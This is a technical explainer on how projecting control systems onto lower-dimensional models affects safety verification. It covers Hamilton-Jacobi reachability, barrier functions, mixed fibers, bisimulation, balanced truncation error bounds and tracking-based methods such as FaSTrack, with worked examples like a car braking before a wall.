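# Dimensionality reduction for safety verification: what is lost when a system is projected onto a low-dimensional safe region

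## What is projected, what counts as safe and what can be lost

Safety verification means proving that a controlled system, such as a robot, car or aircraft, will stay out of a set of unsafe situations for as long as it runs. The standard methods work on the list of numbers that describes the system, and the computation they require grows so fast with the length of the list that engineers often verify a shorter list computed from the full one. This step, called dimensionality reduction, makes the computation possible, but it can also merge a safe situation with an unsafe one, and then it is unclear what a proof about the shorter list guarantees for the real system.

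A car driving straight at a wall shows most of what can go wrong. The car is $d$ metres from the wall and its speed is $v$, between 0 and 20 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², so it needs $v^2/(2\cdot 5)=v^2/10$ metres to stop.

### States, failure and the safe region

The state $x$ of a system is the full list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines how the system moves next. For the car it is $x=(d,v)$. The motion follows $\dot x=f(x,u)$, where $u$ is the input. The car's input is the braking $b$, between 0 and 5, and its equations are $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=-b$ until the car stops. The failure set $\mathcal F$ contains the states to avoid, and engineers usually describe it as $\mathcal F=\{x: c(x)<0\}$ for some function $c$. For the car, $c(x)=d$.

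Being outside the failure set now is not enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes will save it. A safe region therefore has to be a set the system can remain in: from every state in it, some input that the hardware can actually deliver keeps the system in the set for all later time. Control theorists call this property controlled invariance, or forward invariance once the controller is fixed. The largest safe region is

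$$\mathcal S^*=\{x:\ \text{some input } u(\cdot)\text{ keeps } c(x(t))\ge 0 \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}.$$

For the car this is the set of states with $v^2/10\le d$. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) derives the same region for any braking limit $\bar u$, with $v^2/(2\bar u)$ in place of $v^2/10$. The region depends on the car's braking as well as on the failure set. Halving the braking limit doubles the stopping distance and so shrinks the region, even though the wall and the failure set stay the same.

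### Barrier functions and the Hamilton-Jacobi value function

To prove that a set is invariant without simulating every possible future, one looks for a certificate, a function whose checked properties do the proving. A barrier function $h$ is a certificate that is non-negative on the safe set and cannot fall below zero under the controller. The idea goes back to Nagumo in the 1940s, who showed that (given some smoothness) a set $\{h\ge 0\}$ is invariant exactly when $\dot h\ge 0$ at every point of its boundary. The modern version, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out, imposes a condition everywhere and lets $h$ fall while it is still large:

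$$\sup_{u}\ \dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Any reasonably smooth controller whose inputs satisfy the inequality keeps the system in the set.

Take $h=d-v^2/10$ for the car. Then $\dot h=-v(1-b/5)$. At the boundary, where $h=0$, a moving car has to brake at the full 5 m/s². With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, a car travelling at 20 m/s must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more when it is 50 m away, and need not brake at all at 80 m. A safety filter can check the proposed action and correct it only as far as the inequality requires. Other filters leave the controls alone until the last moment and then switch to a rescue manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe one that pulled an F-16 out of a dive in May 2016, less than 3,000 feet above the ground, after the student pilot had passed out.

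The obvious candidate, $h=d$, fails because its derivative, $-v$, does not depend on the braking input. If the car reaches the wall at positive speed, nothing the driver does can keep $d$ from becoming negative. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses the same example and corrects $h$ by including a term for the stopping distance.

For most systems nobody can guess the right $h$. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability (HJ reachability) is a general way to compute one. Its value function is the best worst-case margin that any control can achieve:

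$$V(x)=\sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \inf_{t\ge 0}\ c(x(t)).$$

$V$ is non-negative exactly on the largest safe region. For the car $V=d-v^2/10$, the distance left over after full braking. At 10 m and 15 m/s it is −12.5, meaning that the car would need another 12.5 metres. In discrete time, where $f$ gives the next state, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, write the value as a recursion:

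$$V(x)=\min\{c(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\}.$$

The margin of a state is its margin now or the best margin obtainable from the next state, whichever is smaller. If wind or another vehicle also acts on the system, the usual approach is to treat the disturbance as an opponent who always picks the worst input. (One technicality: $V$ can have kinks where it has no derivative, so Derajić calls it a barrier candidate and not a barrier function.)

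### The cost of a grid

We can write a formula for the car's $V$ because the car has only two variables and simple physics. In general, a solver computes $V$ on a grid. It starts with the value $c(x)$ at every grid point, then works backward in time with an update like the recursion above until the values stop changing.

With 50 points per variable, a two-variable grid has 2,500 points. Six variables need about $1.6\times10^{10}$, which is 125 gigabytes at eight bytes per value. Twelve variables, the usual count for a drone (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates), need $2.4\times10^{20}$, or about two billion terabytes. A coarser grid doesn't solve the problem. Ten points per variable still gives $10^{12}$ points in twelve dimensions, and for the car it would put neighbouring distance values almost nine metres apart. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning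 for Robotics* (2026) adds that an arm usually has at least two state variables per joint, and that searching over gridded inputs adds its own exponential factor. The humanoid in one of the simulations by Tabbara and colleagues has 25 joints, so describing its body takes 50 numbers, not counting those for the objects around it.

Derajić puts the practical limit of grid solvers at roughly five or six variables. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count systems with more than six variables as high-dimensional for much the same reason. Faster hardware reduces computation time, but that time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a grid solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor, and its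 benchmark systems have two to four dimensions.

Projection is one of several ways to avoid this problem. Some systems split exactly into small subsystems, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports exact results from such a split for a ten-dimensional quadrotor model. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) replaces the grid with sampled trajectories, so memory grows in proportion to the number of variables. Other methods train a neural network to approximate $V$, as Derajić does for systems with up to 13 states.

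A learned $V$ is hard to check. *Contract2Reach* (2026) compares one with the true answer in 40 dimensions, but only because 39 of the controls act independently, which reduces the exact calculation to one-variable expressions and a search over arrival times. Without such structure, test flights have to replace proof. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) compares three learned methods on a ten-dimensional quadrotor, for which the true value is not available. With the best method, the quadrotor still collided in 0.004 to 0.16% of test flights, and with one of the others in up to 13.2%. These rates are useful, but they don't guarantee safety. Projection instead keeps the exact method and shrinks the system until the method can handle it.

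### Encoders, fibers and two ways to be wrong

An encoder, $z=E(x)$, maps the system's state $x$ to a lower-dimensional latent state $z$. An engineer may design the encoder by hand or train it on sensor data. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) allow both in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. They explain that verification takes less computation in the smaller space, but the guarantee is needed for the original system.

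The states that share a latent state $z$ form a fiber, $E^{-1}(z)=\{x:E(x)=z\}$. Suppose the encoder for the car keeps only the distance, $E(d,v)=d$. The fiber at 10 m then contains the car at that distance at every speed from 0 to 20 m/s. Speeds up to 10 m/s are safe, and higher speeds are unsafe. All speeds in the range are safe only at distances of 40 m or more. Every distance between 0 and 40 m has a mixed fiber, which contains both safe and unsafe states.

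A rule whose only input is $z$ must give the same answer for every state in a fiber. On a mixed fiber, it must therefore make one of two errors: accept an unsafe state, such as the fast car, or refuse a safe one, such as the slow car. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves this for any filter that decides from the latent state and a proposed action. The proof takes one line, because such a filter depends on the state only through $z$. More training data or a better classifier cannot change this while the encoder stays the same.

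The size of the error depends on how often the system visits the mixed fibers. Suppose $d$ is uniform between 0 and 80 m, and $v$ is uniform and independent of $d$. Then one sixth of all states are unsafe. A rule that accepts every distance above some threshold gives the following results.

| Accept from | Safe states refused | Unsafe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0% | 100% |
| 10 m | 5% | 50% |
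| 20 m | 14% | 21% |
| 30 m | 26% | 5% |
| 40 m | 40% | 0% |

The last row is the rule that refuses every mixed distance, and it rejects 40% of the safe states. On a plot of distance against speed, the safe states below 40 m cover an area of $\int_0^{40}\sqrt{10d}\,\mathrm{d}d\approx 533$, and those above it cover $40\times20=800$. (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian count a share of this kind from recorded data and call it the overlap.) Each time the threshold rises by 10 m, the rule rejects more additional safe states and fewer additional unsafe ones. Moving it from 0 to 10 m rejects half of the unsafe states and 5% of the safe ones, while moving it from 30 to 40 m rejects the last 5% of the unsafe states and another 14% of the safe ones.

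Now let the encoder keep a different single number, $s=d-v^2/10$. The fiber at $s=5$ contains a car parked 5 m from the wall and a car doing 20 m/s at 45 m. Both are safe, as is every other state on that fiber. No fiber is mixed, and a rule that accepts when $s\ge 0$ makes no errors. If the encoder keeps only the speed, every fiber except the one at $v=0$ is mixed. All three encoders keep one number out of two, but a fully cautious rule, which refuses every mixed fiber, refuses 0% of safe states with $s$, 40% with the earlier encoder and nearly 100% with speed alone. The loss therefore depends on what the encoder keeps as well as on how many numbers it keeps.

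Even $s$ is not enough to predict what an action will do, although it determines whether a state is safe. If both cars on the fiber at $s=5$ coast for one second, the parked one stays where it is, while the fast one reaches 25 m, still moving at 20 m/s, with $s=-15$. A filter that applies full brakes the instant $s$ reaches zero needs only $s$, because full braking holds $s$ constant, but a filter that evaluates actions a second ahead also needs the speed. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore define mixed fibers, which they call "contaminated", relative to a particular action.

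### Three responses to a mixed fiber

Faced with a mixed fiber, an engineer can assume the worst, state a probability, or change what the encoder keeps.

Assuming the worst means scoring each latent state by the most dangerous state behind it. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, write the condition for a latent certificate $\phi$ as

$$\phi(z)\le\inf\{h(x): x\in E^{-1}(z),\ x \text{ reachable}\}.$$

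For the car with only $d$ kept, the best choice is $\phi(d)=d-40$. The 40 metres is the difference in safety between the slowest and the fastest car at the same distance, an instance of the fiber defect. The resulting rule is sound but far too cautious at low speeds. It makes every car brake fully at 40 m, so a car moving at 2 m/s stops 39.6 m short of the wall. Considering only reachable states reduces this caution. If a limiter holds the car to 10 m/s, the certificate becomes $d-10$.

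The size of the safe region also depends on where the worst case is applied. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that drop a variable from the equations and treat it as a disturbance, so that any error is on the cautious side. Applied naively to the car, this lets the speed change arbitrarily at every moment. The worst case is a constant 20 m/s, at which the car covers 80 m in four seconds, so no distance in the range is safe for longer than that.

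Zhou and colleagues accept that states with different safety can share one simplified state. They assign each simplified state a probability $\Gamma(z)$ that the full state behind it is safe, and define the low-dimensional safe region as the simplified states where $\Gamma$ exceeds a chosen threshold. For the car with uniform speeds, $\Gamma(d)=\sqrt{d/40}$ below 40 m, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts distances beyond 10 m and a threshold of 0.9 accepts those beyond 32.4 m. This accepts many of the slow cars that the worst-case rule rejects, but $\Gamma$ describes a population of cars and cannot establish whether a particular car is safe. Its accuracy also depends on the assumed speeds. If every car at 10 m is travelling at 15 m/s, the true probability there is zero, not one half.

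Changing what the encoder keeps is the only response that removes the mixed fiber itself. For the car, the ideal single number to keep is the value function, $d-v^2/10$, but for a large system nobody could compute the value function in the first place. In practice, people train the encoder toward it. Tabbara and colleagues found that collision avoidance improved substantially when they kept training a pre-trained image encoder alongside the safety filter instead of freezing it.

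Sometimes a variable is missing from the projection because the sensors did not record it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. A colour camera shows temperature poorly, and the filter that used only colour images failed in 85% of trials. The filter that also used an infrared camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. Retraining an encoder can recover information that it discarded, but recovering a variable that was never recorded requires another sensor.

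## Reduced models with known equations and proven error bounds

When an engineer drops a variable from known equations, it is only partly lost, because the equations still describe how it could have affected the others, which isn't the case for a variable that no sensor recorded. Between about 2000 and 2017, most researchers who verified systems using reduced models relied on this. They assumed that they knew the full system's equations, calculated in advance how far the reduced model could deviate from the full system, and increased the required safety margin by that amount.

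### Treating a missing coordinate as an opponent

Mitchell and Tomlin (2002), in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, took two aircraft flying in a plane, each at a speed of 5 and able to turn at up to 1 radian per unit of time. They collide if they come within 5 units of each other. One aircraft, the evader, tries to avoid this, and the calculation assumes that the other, the pursuer, tries to bring it about. Only relative position and heading matter, so the state has three variables: the pursuer's position $(x_1,x_2)$ as seen from the evader, and its relative heading $x_3$. With $a$ and $b$ as the turn rates of evader and pursuer,

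$$\dot x_1=-5+5\cos x_3+a\,x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=5\sin x_3-a\,x_1,\qquad \dot x_3=b-a.$$

A three-variable grid solver needed about 20 minutes to find every state from which the pursuer can force a collision. To get rid of the heading, Mitchell and Tomlin did the following:

1. They projected the collision set onto the plane of positions, which gives a circle of radius 5.
2. They kept the first two equations and dropped the third.
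3. The heading $x_3$ still appears in the two remaining equations. They let it take any value from 0 to $2\pi$, and at every point and every instant the solver picks the value that is worst for the evader.
4. They solved this two-variable game and treated a position as unsafe, whatever the heading, if it lay in the resulting set.

Any error in the result overestimates the set of unsafe states. In a real encounter, the true heading at each moment is one of the values that the solver may pick, so an evader that can survive every encounter the reduced game allows can survive the real one. Mitchell and Tomlin stated the general version as a conjecture, with an informal argument. For most systems, they had to bound the missing coordinate using other projections, so its range changed with time and position, and the available theorems covered only fixed ranges. The aircraft example avoids this difficulty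 because a heading always lies between 0 and $2\pi$.

The two-variable calculation took less than a minute, on a finer grid. The pursuer's turn rate $b$ appears only in the dropped equation, so the reduced model lets a pursuer with a real turning radius of 5 units reverse direction instantly. Surprisingly, the computed set in this case still matched the projection of the true unsafe set to within the accuracy of the grid, and no sound rule that ignores heading can do better.

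The remaining loss comes from mixed fibers. For example, when the pursuer is 6 units straight ahead, the evader is safe if both aircraft fly in the same direction. If they fly head-on, they close at 10 units per unit of time and collide a tenth of a time unit later, whatever the evader does. The relative position is the same in both cases, so the reduced rule has to reject both.

The extra freedom does more harm in other cases. For the braking car, it leaves no distance safe for longer than four seconds. In a second example, Mitchell and Tomlin followed a ball circling a vertical axis. Its projection from above stays a circle of the right size because height doesn't affect the motion. In a projection from the side, the motion depends on the missing coordinate, and the circle grows into a rectangle within half a turn. They could limit this growth by intersecting the three projections and trimming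 whatever fell outside the intersection. When they tilted the axis by 45°, so that no projection lined up with the motion, the overapproximation became much larger.

For some problems the method accepts nothing. For example, an aircraft's flight envelope may limit every variable, so each fiber contains some state outside it. Mitchell and Tomlin sketched a change of coordinates that turns the set inside out for such cases, but they demonstrated it only on a circle.

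### When a smaller model loses nothing

Seen from above, the ball is an example of an exact reduction. Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar if each can match every move of the other while producing the same outputs. Van der Schaft (2004), in *Equivalence of dynamical systems by bisimulation*, worked out what this means for linear systems with inputs and disturbances. Take a system without disturbances, $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, whose outputs $y=Cx$ are the quantities that the safety requirement limits. For an encoder $z=Ex$ and a reduced model $\dot z=A_rz+B_ru$, $y_r=C_rz$, his conditions become

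$$EA=A_rE,\qquad EB=B_r,\qquad C=C_rE.$$

States on the same fiber must have the same outputs, and the same input must take them to the same next fiber. A verdict of safe or unsafe on the reduced model then also holds for the full system.

Few systems can be reduced exactly. *Bisimilar control affine systems* (2004) proves that, for a class of nonlinear systems, bisimilar systems of different dimension always arise by factoring out a particular invariant structure. A system in this class that lacks the structure therefore has no smaller exact version. Even when a model has the structure, a small change in a coefficient can destroy it.

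### A function that bounds the error for all time

Girard and Pappas (2005), in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, therefore asked for outputs that stay close instead of identical. Their tool is a bisimulation function $\rho(x,z)$, which assigns a number to each pair of full and reduced states and has two properties:

- $\rho(x,z)\ge\|Cx-C_rz\|$, so it is never smaller than the current gap between the outputs.
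- Whatever disturbance acts on one system, some allowed disturbance of the other keeps $\rho$ from increasing.

The guarantee follows in one line. If the two systems start with $\rho\le\delta$, then

$$\|y(t)-y_r(t)\|\le\rho(t)\le\rho(0)\le\delta\quad\text{for all } t\ge0.$$

If every output of the reduced model stays more than $\delta$ away from the unsafe set, the full system is safe. To check this, one shrinks the safe set by $\delta$ and verifies that the reduced model's outputs stay inside the smaller set. If the check fails, the full system may still be safe.

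Their smallest example compares $\dot x=-x+u$, where the disturbance $u$ lies between 0 and 1, with $\dot z=-z$, which has no disturbance. The gap $e=x-z$ follows $\dot e=-e+u$, so it shrinks whenever it exceeds 1. The function $\rho=\max(|x-z|,1)$ therefore never increases, and two systems that start at the same value stay within 1 of each other. Changing the reduced model to $\dot z=-z+0.5$ lowers the bound to 0.5, because the part of the disturbance it misses then lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

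For larger linear systems Girard and Pappas used

$$\rho=\max\left(\alpha,\sqrt{\xi^\top M\xi}\right),\qquad \xi=(x,z).$$

The square root covers the decaying effect of the initial states, and $\alpha$ covers the lasting difference that the disturbances cause. A standard optimisation finds the matrix $M$. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Constrained Linear Systems* (2007) presents MATISSE, a Matlab toolbox that evaluates the precision of a given projection. The method works for any stable linear system with bounded inputs. The reduced model has to reproduce any unstable part exactly, since an error there generally grows without limit.

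In a test with ten variables, four of them unstable, a four-variable model was too crude to prove safety, and a six-variable model succeeded. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, repeated this with 100 variables, six of them unstable. Six variables again fell short, and ten were enough. The ten-variable check took about 4 seconds, including the error bound, against 51 seconds for the full system. So nobody needed the reduction to solve this particular problem, but it illustrates the trade-off well. As Girard and Pappas point out, a system that stays farther from danger tolerates a larger $\delta$ and so a smaller model. (A one-sided version, the simulation function, later let roboticists make a robot follow a simplified model.)

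### Balanced truncation

A bisimulation function measures the loss of a projection that somebody has already chosen. For stable linear systems, balanced truncation is the standard way to choose one. It starts from two matrices, the Gramians $P$ and $Q$, which solve

$$AP+PA^\top+BB^\top=0,\qquad A^\top Q+QA+C^\top C=0.$$

$P$ is large in directions where the inputs easily push the state, and $Q$ is large in directions that strongly affect later outputs. The Hankel singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_n$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$. In suitable coordinates both Gramians equal the diagonal matrix of these values, so the directions that are hard to reach are also the ones that hardly show in the output. The reduced model keeps the first $k$ coordinates and drops the rest. As *Effective error estimation for model reduction with inhomogeneous initial conditions*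 (2022) states the classical result, its output then satisfies

$$\|y-y_r\|_{L^2}\le 2(\sigma_{k+1}+\dots+\sigma_n)\,\|u\|_{L^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_{L^2}$ is the square root of the squared signal added up over time. *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) credits the bound to Enns and notes that it is exact when the method discards a single value.

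A system small enough to work through by hand has one slow and one fast variable,

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+u,\qquad \dot x_2=-10x_2+u,\qquad y=x_1+x_2.$$

Both Gramians have diagonal entries 1/2 and 1/20 and off-diagonal entries 1/11, which gives Hankel singular values of 0.518 and 0.032. Balanced truncation keeps $z=0.98x_1+0.19x_2$, with $\dot z=-1.328z+1.172u$ and $y_r=1.172z$. Under a constant input of 1, the full system's output settles at 1.1 and the reduced model's at 1.035. The difference of 0.065 is twice the discarded singular value, which matches the error bound.

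### From a gain to a bound at every instant

Shrinking the safe set by 0.065 is not enough to guarantee safety. If the input can vary between −1 and 1 and switches between the two at the worst moments, the outputs differ by up to 0.183 at a single instant, almost three times as much. The $L^2$ norm hides such peaks because it adds up squared error over the whole run, and a short peak adds little. An error of 1 that lasts a hundredth of a second has a norm of only 0.1, but a collision can happen in that time. Also, a nonzero constant input that never stops has an infinite $L^2$ norm, so the bound no longer limits the error. For these reasons, Girard and Pappas argued that only a bound on the largest error at any time makes sense for safety.

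The classical bound also assumes that the system starts at zero. If the example starts at $x_1=1$, $x_2=-1$ with no input, the true output is 0, but the encoder gives $z=0.79$ and the reduced model outputs 0.93. The bound on the error is zero because the input is zero. A method that ignores the initial state is of little use in verification, where that state is usually uncertain. Schröder and Voigt (2020), in *Balanced Truncation Model Reduction with A Priori Error Bounds for LTI Systems*, developed a modified reduction with a bound that holds for nonzero initial states.

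Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, dealt with both problems by splitting the error in two. One part, $e_2$, comes from the inputs. For each output they bound it at every instant by

$$|e_2(t)|\le 2\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}(2j-1)\,\sigma_j\cdot\sup_t\|u(t)\|.$$

In the example this gives $2\cdot3\cdot0.0323=0.194$, just above the true worst case of 0.183. The factor $2j-1$ is needed for the bound to hold at every instant. It grows with the dimension, so in a system with 270 variables the last discarded value has a weight of 539.

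The other part, $e_1$, comes from the initial state. Tran and colleagues stack the full and reduced states into one vector, whose length cannot grow once the inputs are zero. The error is then at most the largest initial length times the length of the row that computes the output difference. This bound can be quite loose. For the starting point above, it is 2.98, while the true error is 0.93. The printed theorem uses the square of the row's length, but the proof supports the length itself. For rows shorter than 1, the printed version is too small, so it would be wise to recompute these terms before relying on them. An optimisation similar to Girard and Pappas's gives a tighter bound but takes much longer.

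Adding the two parts gives a bound $\delta_i$ for each output $i$. A requirement $g_1y_1+\dots+g_py_p\le c$ on the full system becomes a stricter requirement on the reduced model, whose right-hand side is $c-\sum_i|g_i|\delta_i$. If the reduced model meets the stricter requirement, the full system is safe. If the check is inconclusive, the procedure adds a variable to the reduced model and repeats the check.

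### A space station in ten variables

Tran and colleagues' main test case was a model of one component of the International Space Station, with 270 variables, three inputs and three outputs. SpaceEx, a tool that computes reachable sets, did not finish on the full model within two hours. Building and checking a reduced model with ten variables took 85 seconds in total.

One requirement was that the third output stay between −0.0005 and 0.0005. The proven error bound for this output is 1.7, which is 3,400 times the limit, so shrinking the safe set by it leaves nothing to verify. Almost all of the 1.7 comes from the input term. Tran and colleagues replaced that term with a simulated value, obtained by integrating the size of the difference between the two systems' responses to a brief pulse. This gave 0.00009, and together with 0.00021 for the initial state the bound became 0.0003. The reduced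 model then had to keep the third output within ±0.0002, so the error used up 60% of the margin. Another requirement, $945y_1+326y_2\le0.95$, tightened by

$$945\cdot0.00044+326\cdot0.00028\approx0.51,$$

to 0.44. The ten-variable model met every tightened requirement over 20 seconds, and Tran and colleagues concluded that the full system is safe for that period.

The pulse calculation needs one simulation per input and covers every input signal of the allowed size, so its conclusion does not depend on the choice of test scenarios. However, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that numerical error can make a simulated bound too small. They suggest inflating the bound by an assumed percentage, so the verdict is a proof only if that percentage is large enough to cover the error.

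The other benchmarks had very different margins. The times below include building the reduced model, and the last two columns give the error bound for the output the limit applies to.

| System | Variables | Full check | Reduced check | Output limit | Proven bound | With simulated input term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 28 to 10 | 287 s | 81 s | 10 | 1.9 | 0.053 |
| Building | 48 to 6 | 893 s | 44 s | 0.008 | 0.28 | 0.012 |
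| Partial differential equation | 84 to 6 | over 2 h | 402 s | 12 | 0.89 | 0.033 |
| Space station | 270 to 10 | over 2 h | 85 s | 0.0005 | 1.7 | 0.0003 |
| "FOM" benchmark | 1,006 to 10 | over 2 h | 83 s | 45 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

For the partial differential equation and the 1,006-variable benchmark, even the proven bound is less than a tenth of the limit. The building's check ran 20 times faster after reduction, but both bounds exceed the limit. With an error of 0.012, the reduced output would have to stay below −0.004 for the whole run to prove that the real output stays below 0.008, so the speed-up is probably useless for this requirement. How well a system reduces depends less on its number of variables than on how steeply its Hankel singular values fall, how far from zero it starts and how much room the requirement leaves.

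Earlier methods did better on some of the small systems. Simulating from every corner of the set of initial states, as Han and Krogh proposed in 2004, gave a bound of 0.0058 for the building, which is under the limit. But this took about 2,000 simulations, and the space station would need $2^{270}$. MATISSE gave a bound of 160 for the ten-variable helicopter, which is far too large to use, and ran out of time on the two largest systems.

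Tran and colleagues gave a complete safety verdict for one other system, a pair of motors that periodically reverse direction, which they reduced from eight variables to five. The error bound enlarged the unsafe ellipses by a factor of 1.57 in every direction, or about 2.5 in area, and the motors still avoided them. Their method for the initial-state term works only for stable linear systems, and they left nonlinear ones to future work.

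### Verifying without a reduced model

Two of the same researchers later found that many large linear systems don't need a reduced model at all. Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, started from the exact solution of $\dot x=Ax$, which is $x(t)=e^{At}x(0)$. For a million variables, the matrix $e^{At}$ takes up about 8 terabytes. But a safety requirement usually concerns a few outputs $y=Cx$, and often only a few numbers $w$ are uncertain at the start, so that $x(0)=Ew$, where $E$ is now the matrix that builds the initial state from $w$. The check then needs only the small matrix in

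$$y(t)=\left(Ce^{At}E\right)w.$$

Balanced truncation removes variables from the equations before solving them, so it has to bound the resulting error. Bak and colleagues simulate all the variables and then discard the irrelevant ones from the answer, which loses no accuracy. Their method needs only one simulation per uncertain number, or one per output if there are fewer outputs. Their largest example, heat spreading through a solid, has a billion variables.

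The paper's small example is an oscillator, $\dot x=y$, $\dot y=-x$, that starts at $x=-5$ with $y$ between 0 and 1 and must avoid $x=4$. The method checks it at multiples of $\pi/4$. At time $3\pi/4$, $x=3.54+0.707\,y(0)$, which equals 4 when $y(0)$ is about 0.66, so the method returns that starting point as a counterexample.

The guarantee covers only the times at which the method checks the system, as the same example shows if $y(0)$ lies between 0 and 0.5 instead. Then $x$ is between 3.54 and 3.89 at time $3\pi/4$ and equals 5 at time $\pi$. Every trajectory crosses 4 between these two checks, but the method would report the system safe. Bak and colleagues note that enlarging the sets can cover the gaps between time steps. They also use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with an error estimate for the simulation, because methods that track guaranteed bounds on every number are too slow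 at this scale. The method checks a system whose controller is already fixed, over a limited time. Unlike Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, it does not look for the largest safe region that some controller could achieve.

If a group of variables evolves without influence from the rest, projecting the system onto that group is exact. A grid solver can then handle each such group separately, as in the quadrotor result of Bansal and colleagues. Decomposition can also be combined with approximation. Girard and Pappas (2007) proved that replacing each component of a system with an approximately bisimilar one yields a system that approximates the original. Decomposition still depends on finding components that are small enough.

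For nonlinear systems that don't split, the main alternative in 2025 and 2026 is to train a neural network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value function $V$. Such solvers handle around ten to thirteen variables without special structure, and they keep all of them. However, they lack an error bound. A proof that the learned function $\hat V$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ above $V$ would make it sound to accept only states with $\hat V\ge\varepsilon$, just as it is sound to shrink a safe set by $\delta$. But the proof would have to hold at every state, including those between the training points, and searching a ten-dimensional space for the worst error requires the exponential computation that the network was meant to avoid. The evidence for these solvers is therefore mostly statistical, such as collision rates in test flights.

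## Keeping robots safe by controlling a simplified model

Engineers write the robot's controller, so they can compute a safe motion for the reduced model and then make the robot follow it. The reduced model therefore doesn't have to predict what the robot will do, but engineers must bound the distance between the robot and the motion it is following. A good controller can keep that distance small even for a nonlinear robot, to which the bound for balanced truncation doesn't apply.

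### Tracking as a pursuit game

*FaSTrack* (2017), short for Fast and Safe Tracking, applied this idea to a ten-variable quadrotor in wind that followed plans made for a three-variable model. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also titled *FaSTrack*, generalised the method and proved it correct. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, engineers write down how the robot moves relative to the planned point.
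2. They treat this as a pursuit game. The planned point flees in any way its simple model allows, the wind helps it, and the robot chases it. A Hamilton-Jacobi solver computes the largest distance that can ever open up if both sides play perfectly. This is the tracking error bound, and the solution also contains the controller that achieves it.
3. During operation, the robot enlarges every obstacle it senses by the bound, and any fast planner finds a path around the enlarged obstacles.
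4. The robot follows the path with any controller it likes and switches to the one from the game when it nears the bound.

The game involves only relative positions, so engineers solve it once and reuse the answer in every environment.

On a straight line, the game can be solved by hand. Suppose the planned point moves at up to 1 m/s and can reverse instantly, while the robot can change its velocity by at most 5 m/s². If the robot is exactly on the point at full speed when the point reverses, they separate at 2 m/s, and the robot ends up $2^2/(2\cdot5)=0.4$ m away before it matches the new velocity. The robot therefore does best to trail the point by 0.2 m. A reversal then carries it from 0.2 m on one side of the point to 0.2 m on the other, so the bound on their separation is 0.2 m. In general, the bound is $v^2/a$ for a point with top speed $v$ and a robot with acceleration limit $a$. It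 holds only if the robot starts with a suitable position and velocity relative to the point, which rules out starting exactly on the point at full speed.

The engineer chooses the planner's speed, and halving it in this example cuts the bound to 0.05 m. Chen and colleagues' running example is a five-variable car that follows a three-variable one. The planned car drives at a constant speed of 0.1 and can change its turn rate instantly, while the real car has to build up both speed and turn rate. If the planned point can outrun the robot, no constant bound exists, but Chen and colleagues prove a bound that grows with time by a known amount. For example, a robot limited to 0.9 m/s would fall another 0.1 m behind our planned point every second, which may be acceptable for a short plan.

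The game still contains the robot's detailed model, so solving it still takes a lot of computation when that model has many dimensions. The method does this computation offline, where it can run for a long time, but the grid solver still has to finish. Chen and colleagues point to polynomial optimisation as an alternative that sometimes scales better but finds only locally optimal solutions. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) uses a neural network for the game, so its tracking bound is an approximation.

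### From a tracking error to a safety margin

Enlarging obstacles is a special case of a rule that works for any safety function $h$ that is non-negative where the robot is allowed to be. Let $p$ be the robot's position and $\hat p$ the planned one, with $\|p-\hat p\|\le\varepsilon$. If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per metre, then

$$h(p)\ \ge\ h(\hat p)-L\,\|p-\hat p\|\ \ge\ h(\hat p)-L\varepsilon.$$

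So if the plan keeps $h$ at or above $L\varepsilon$, the robot keeps it at or above zero.

For distance to an obstacle, $L=1$, so if the robot must stay 0.5 m away and the tracking error is at most 0.2 m, the planner has to keep 0.7 m away. A point-like robot then needs a gap of 1.4 m between two obstacles instead of 1.0 m. It could drive down the middle of a 1.2 m gap with 0.6 m on each side, but the planner will find no path. This happens even if the robot is moving slowly and tracking to within a centimetre, because the bound has to cover the largest error that could occur at any point in any manoeuvre.

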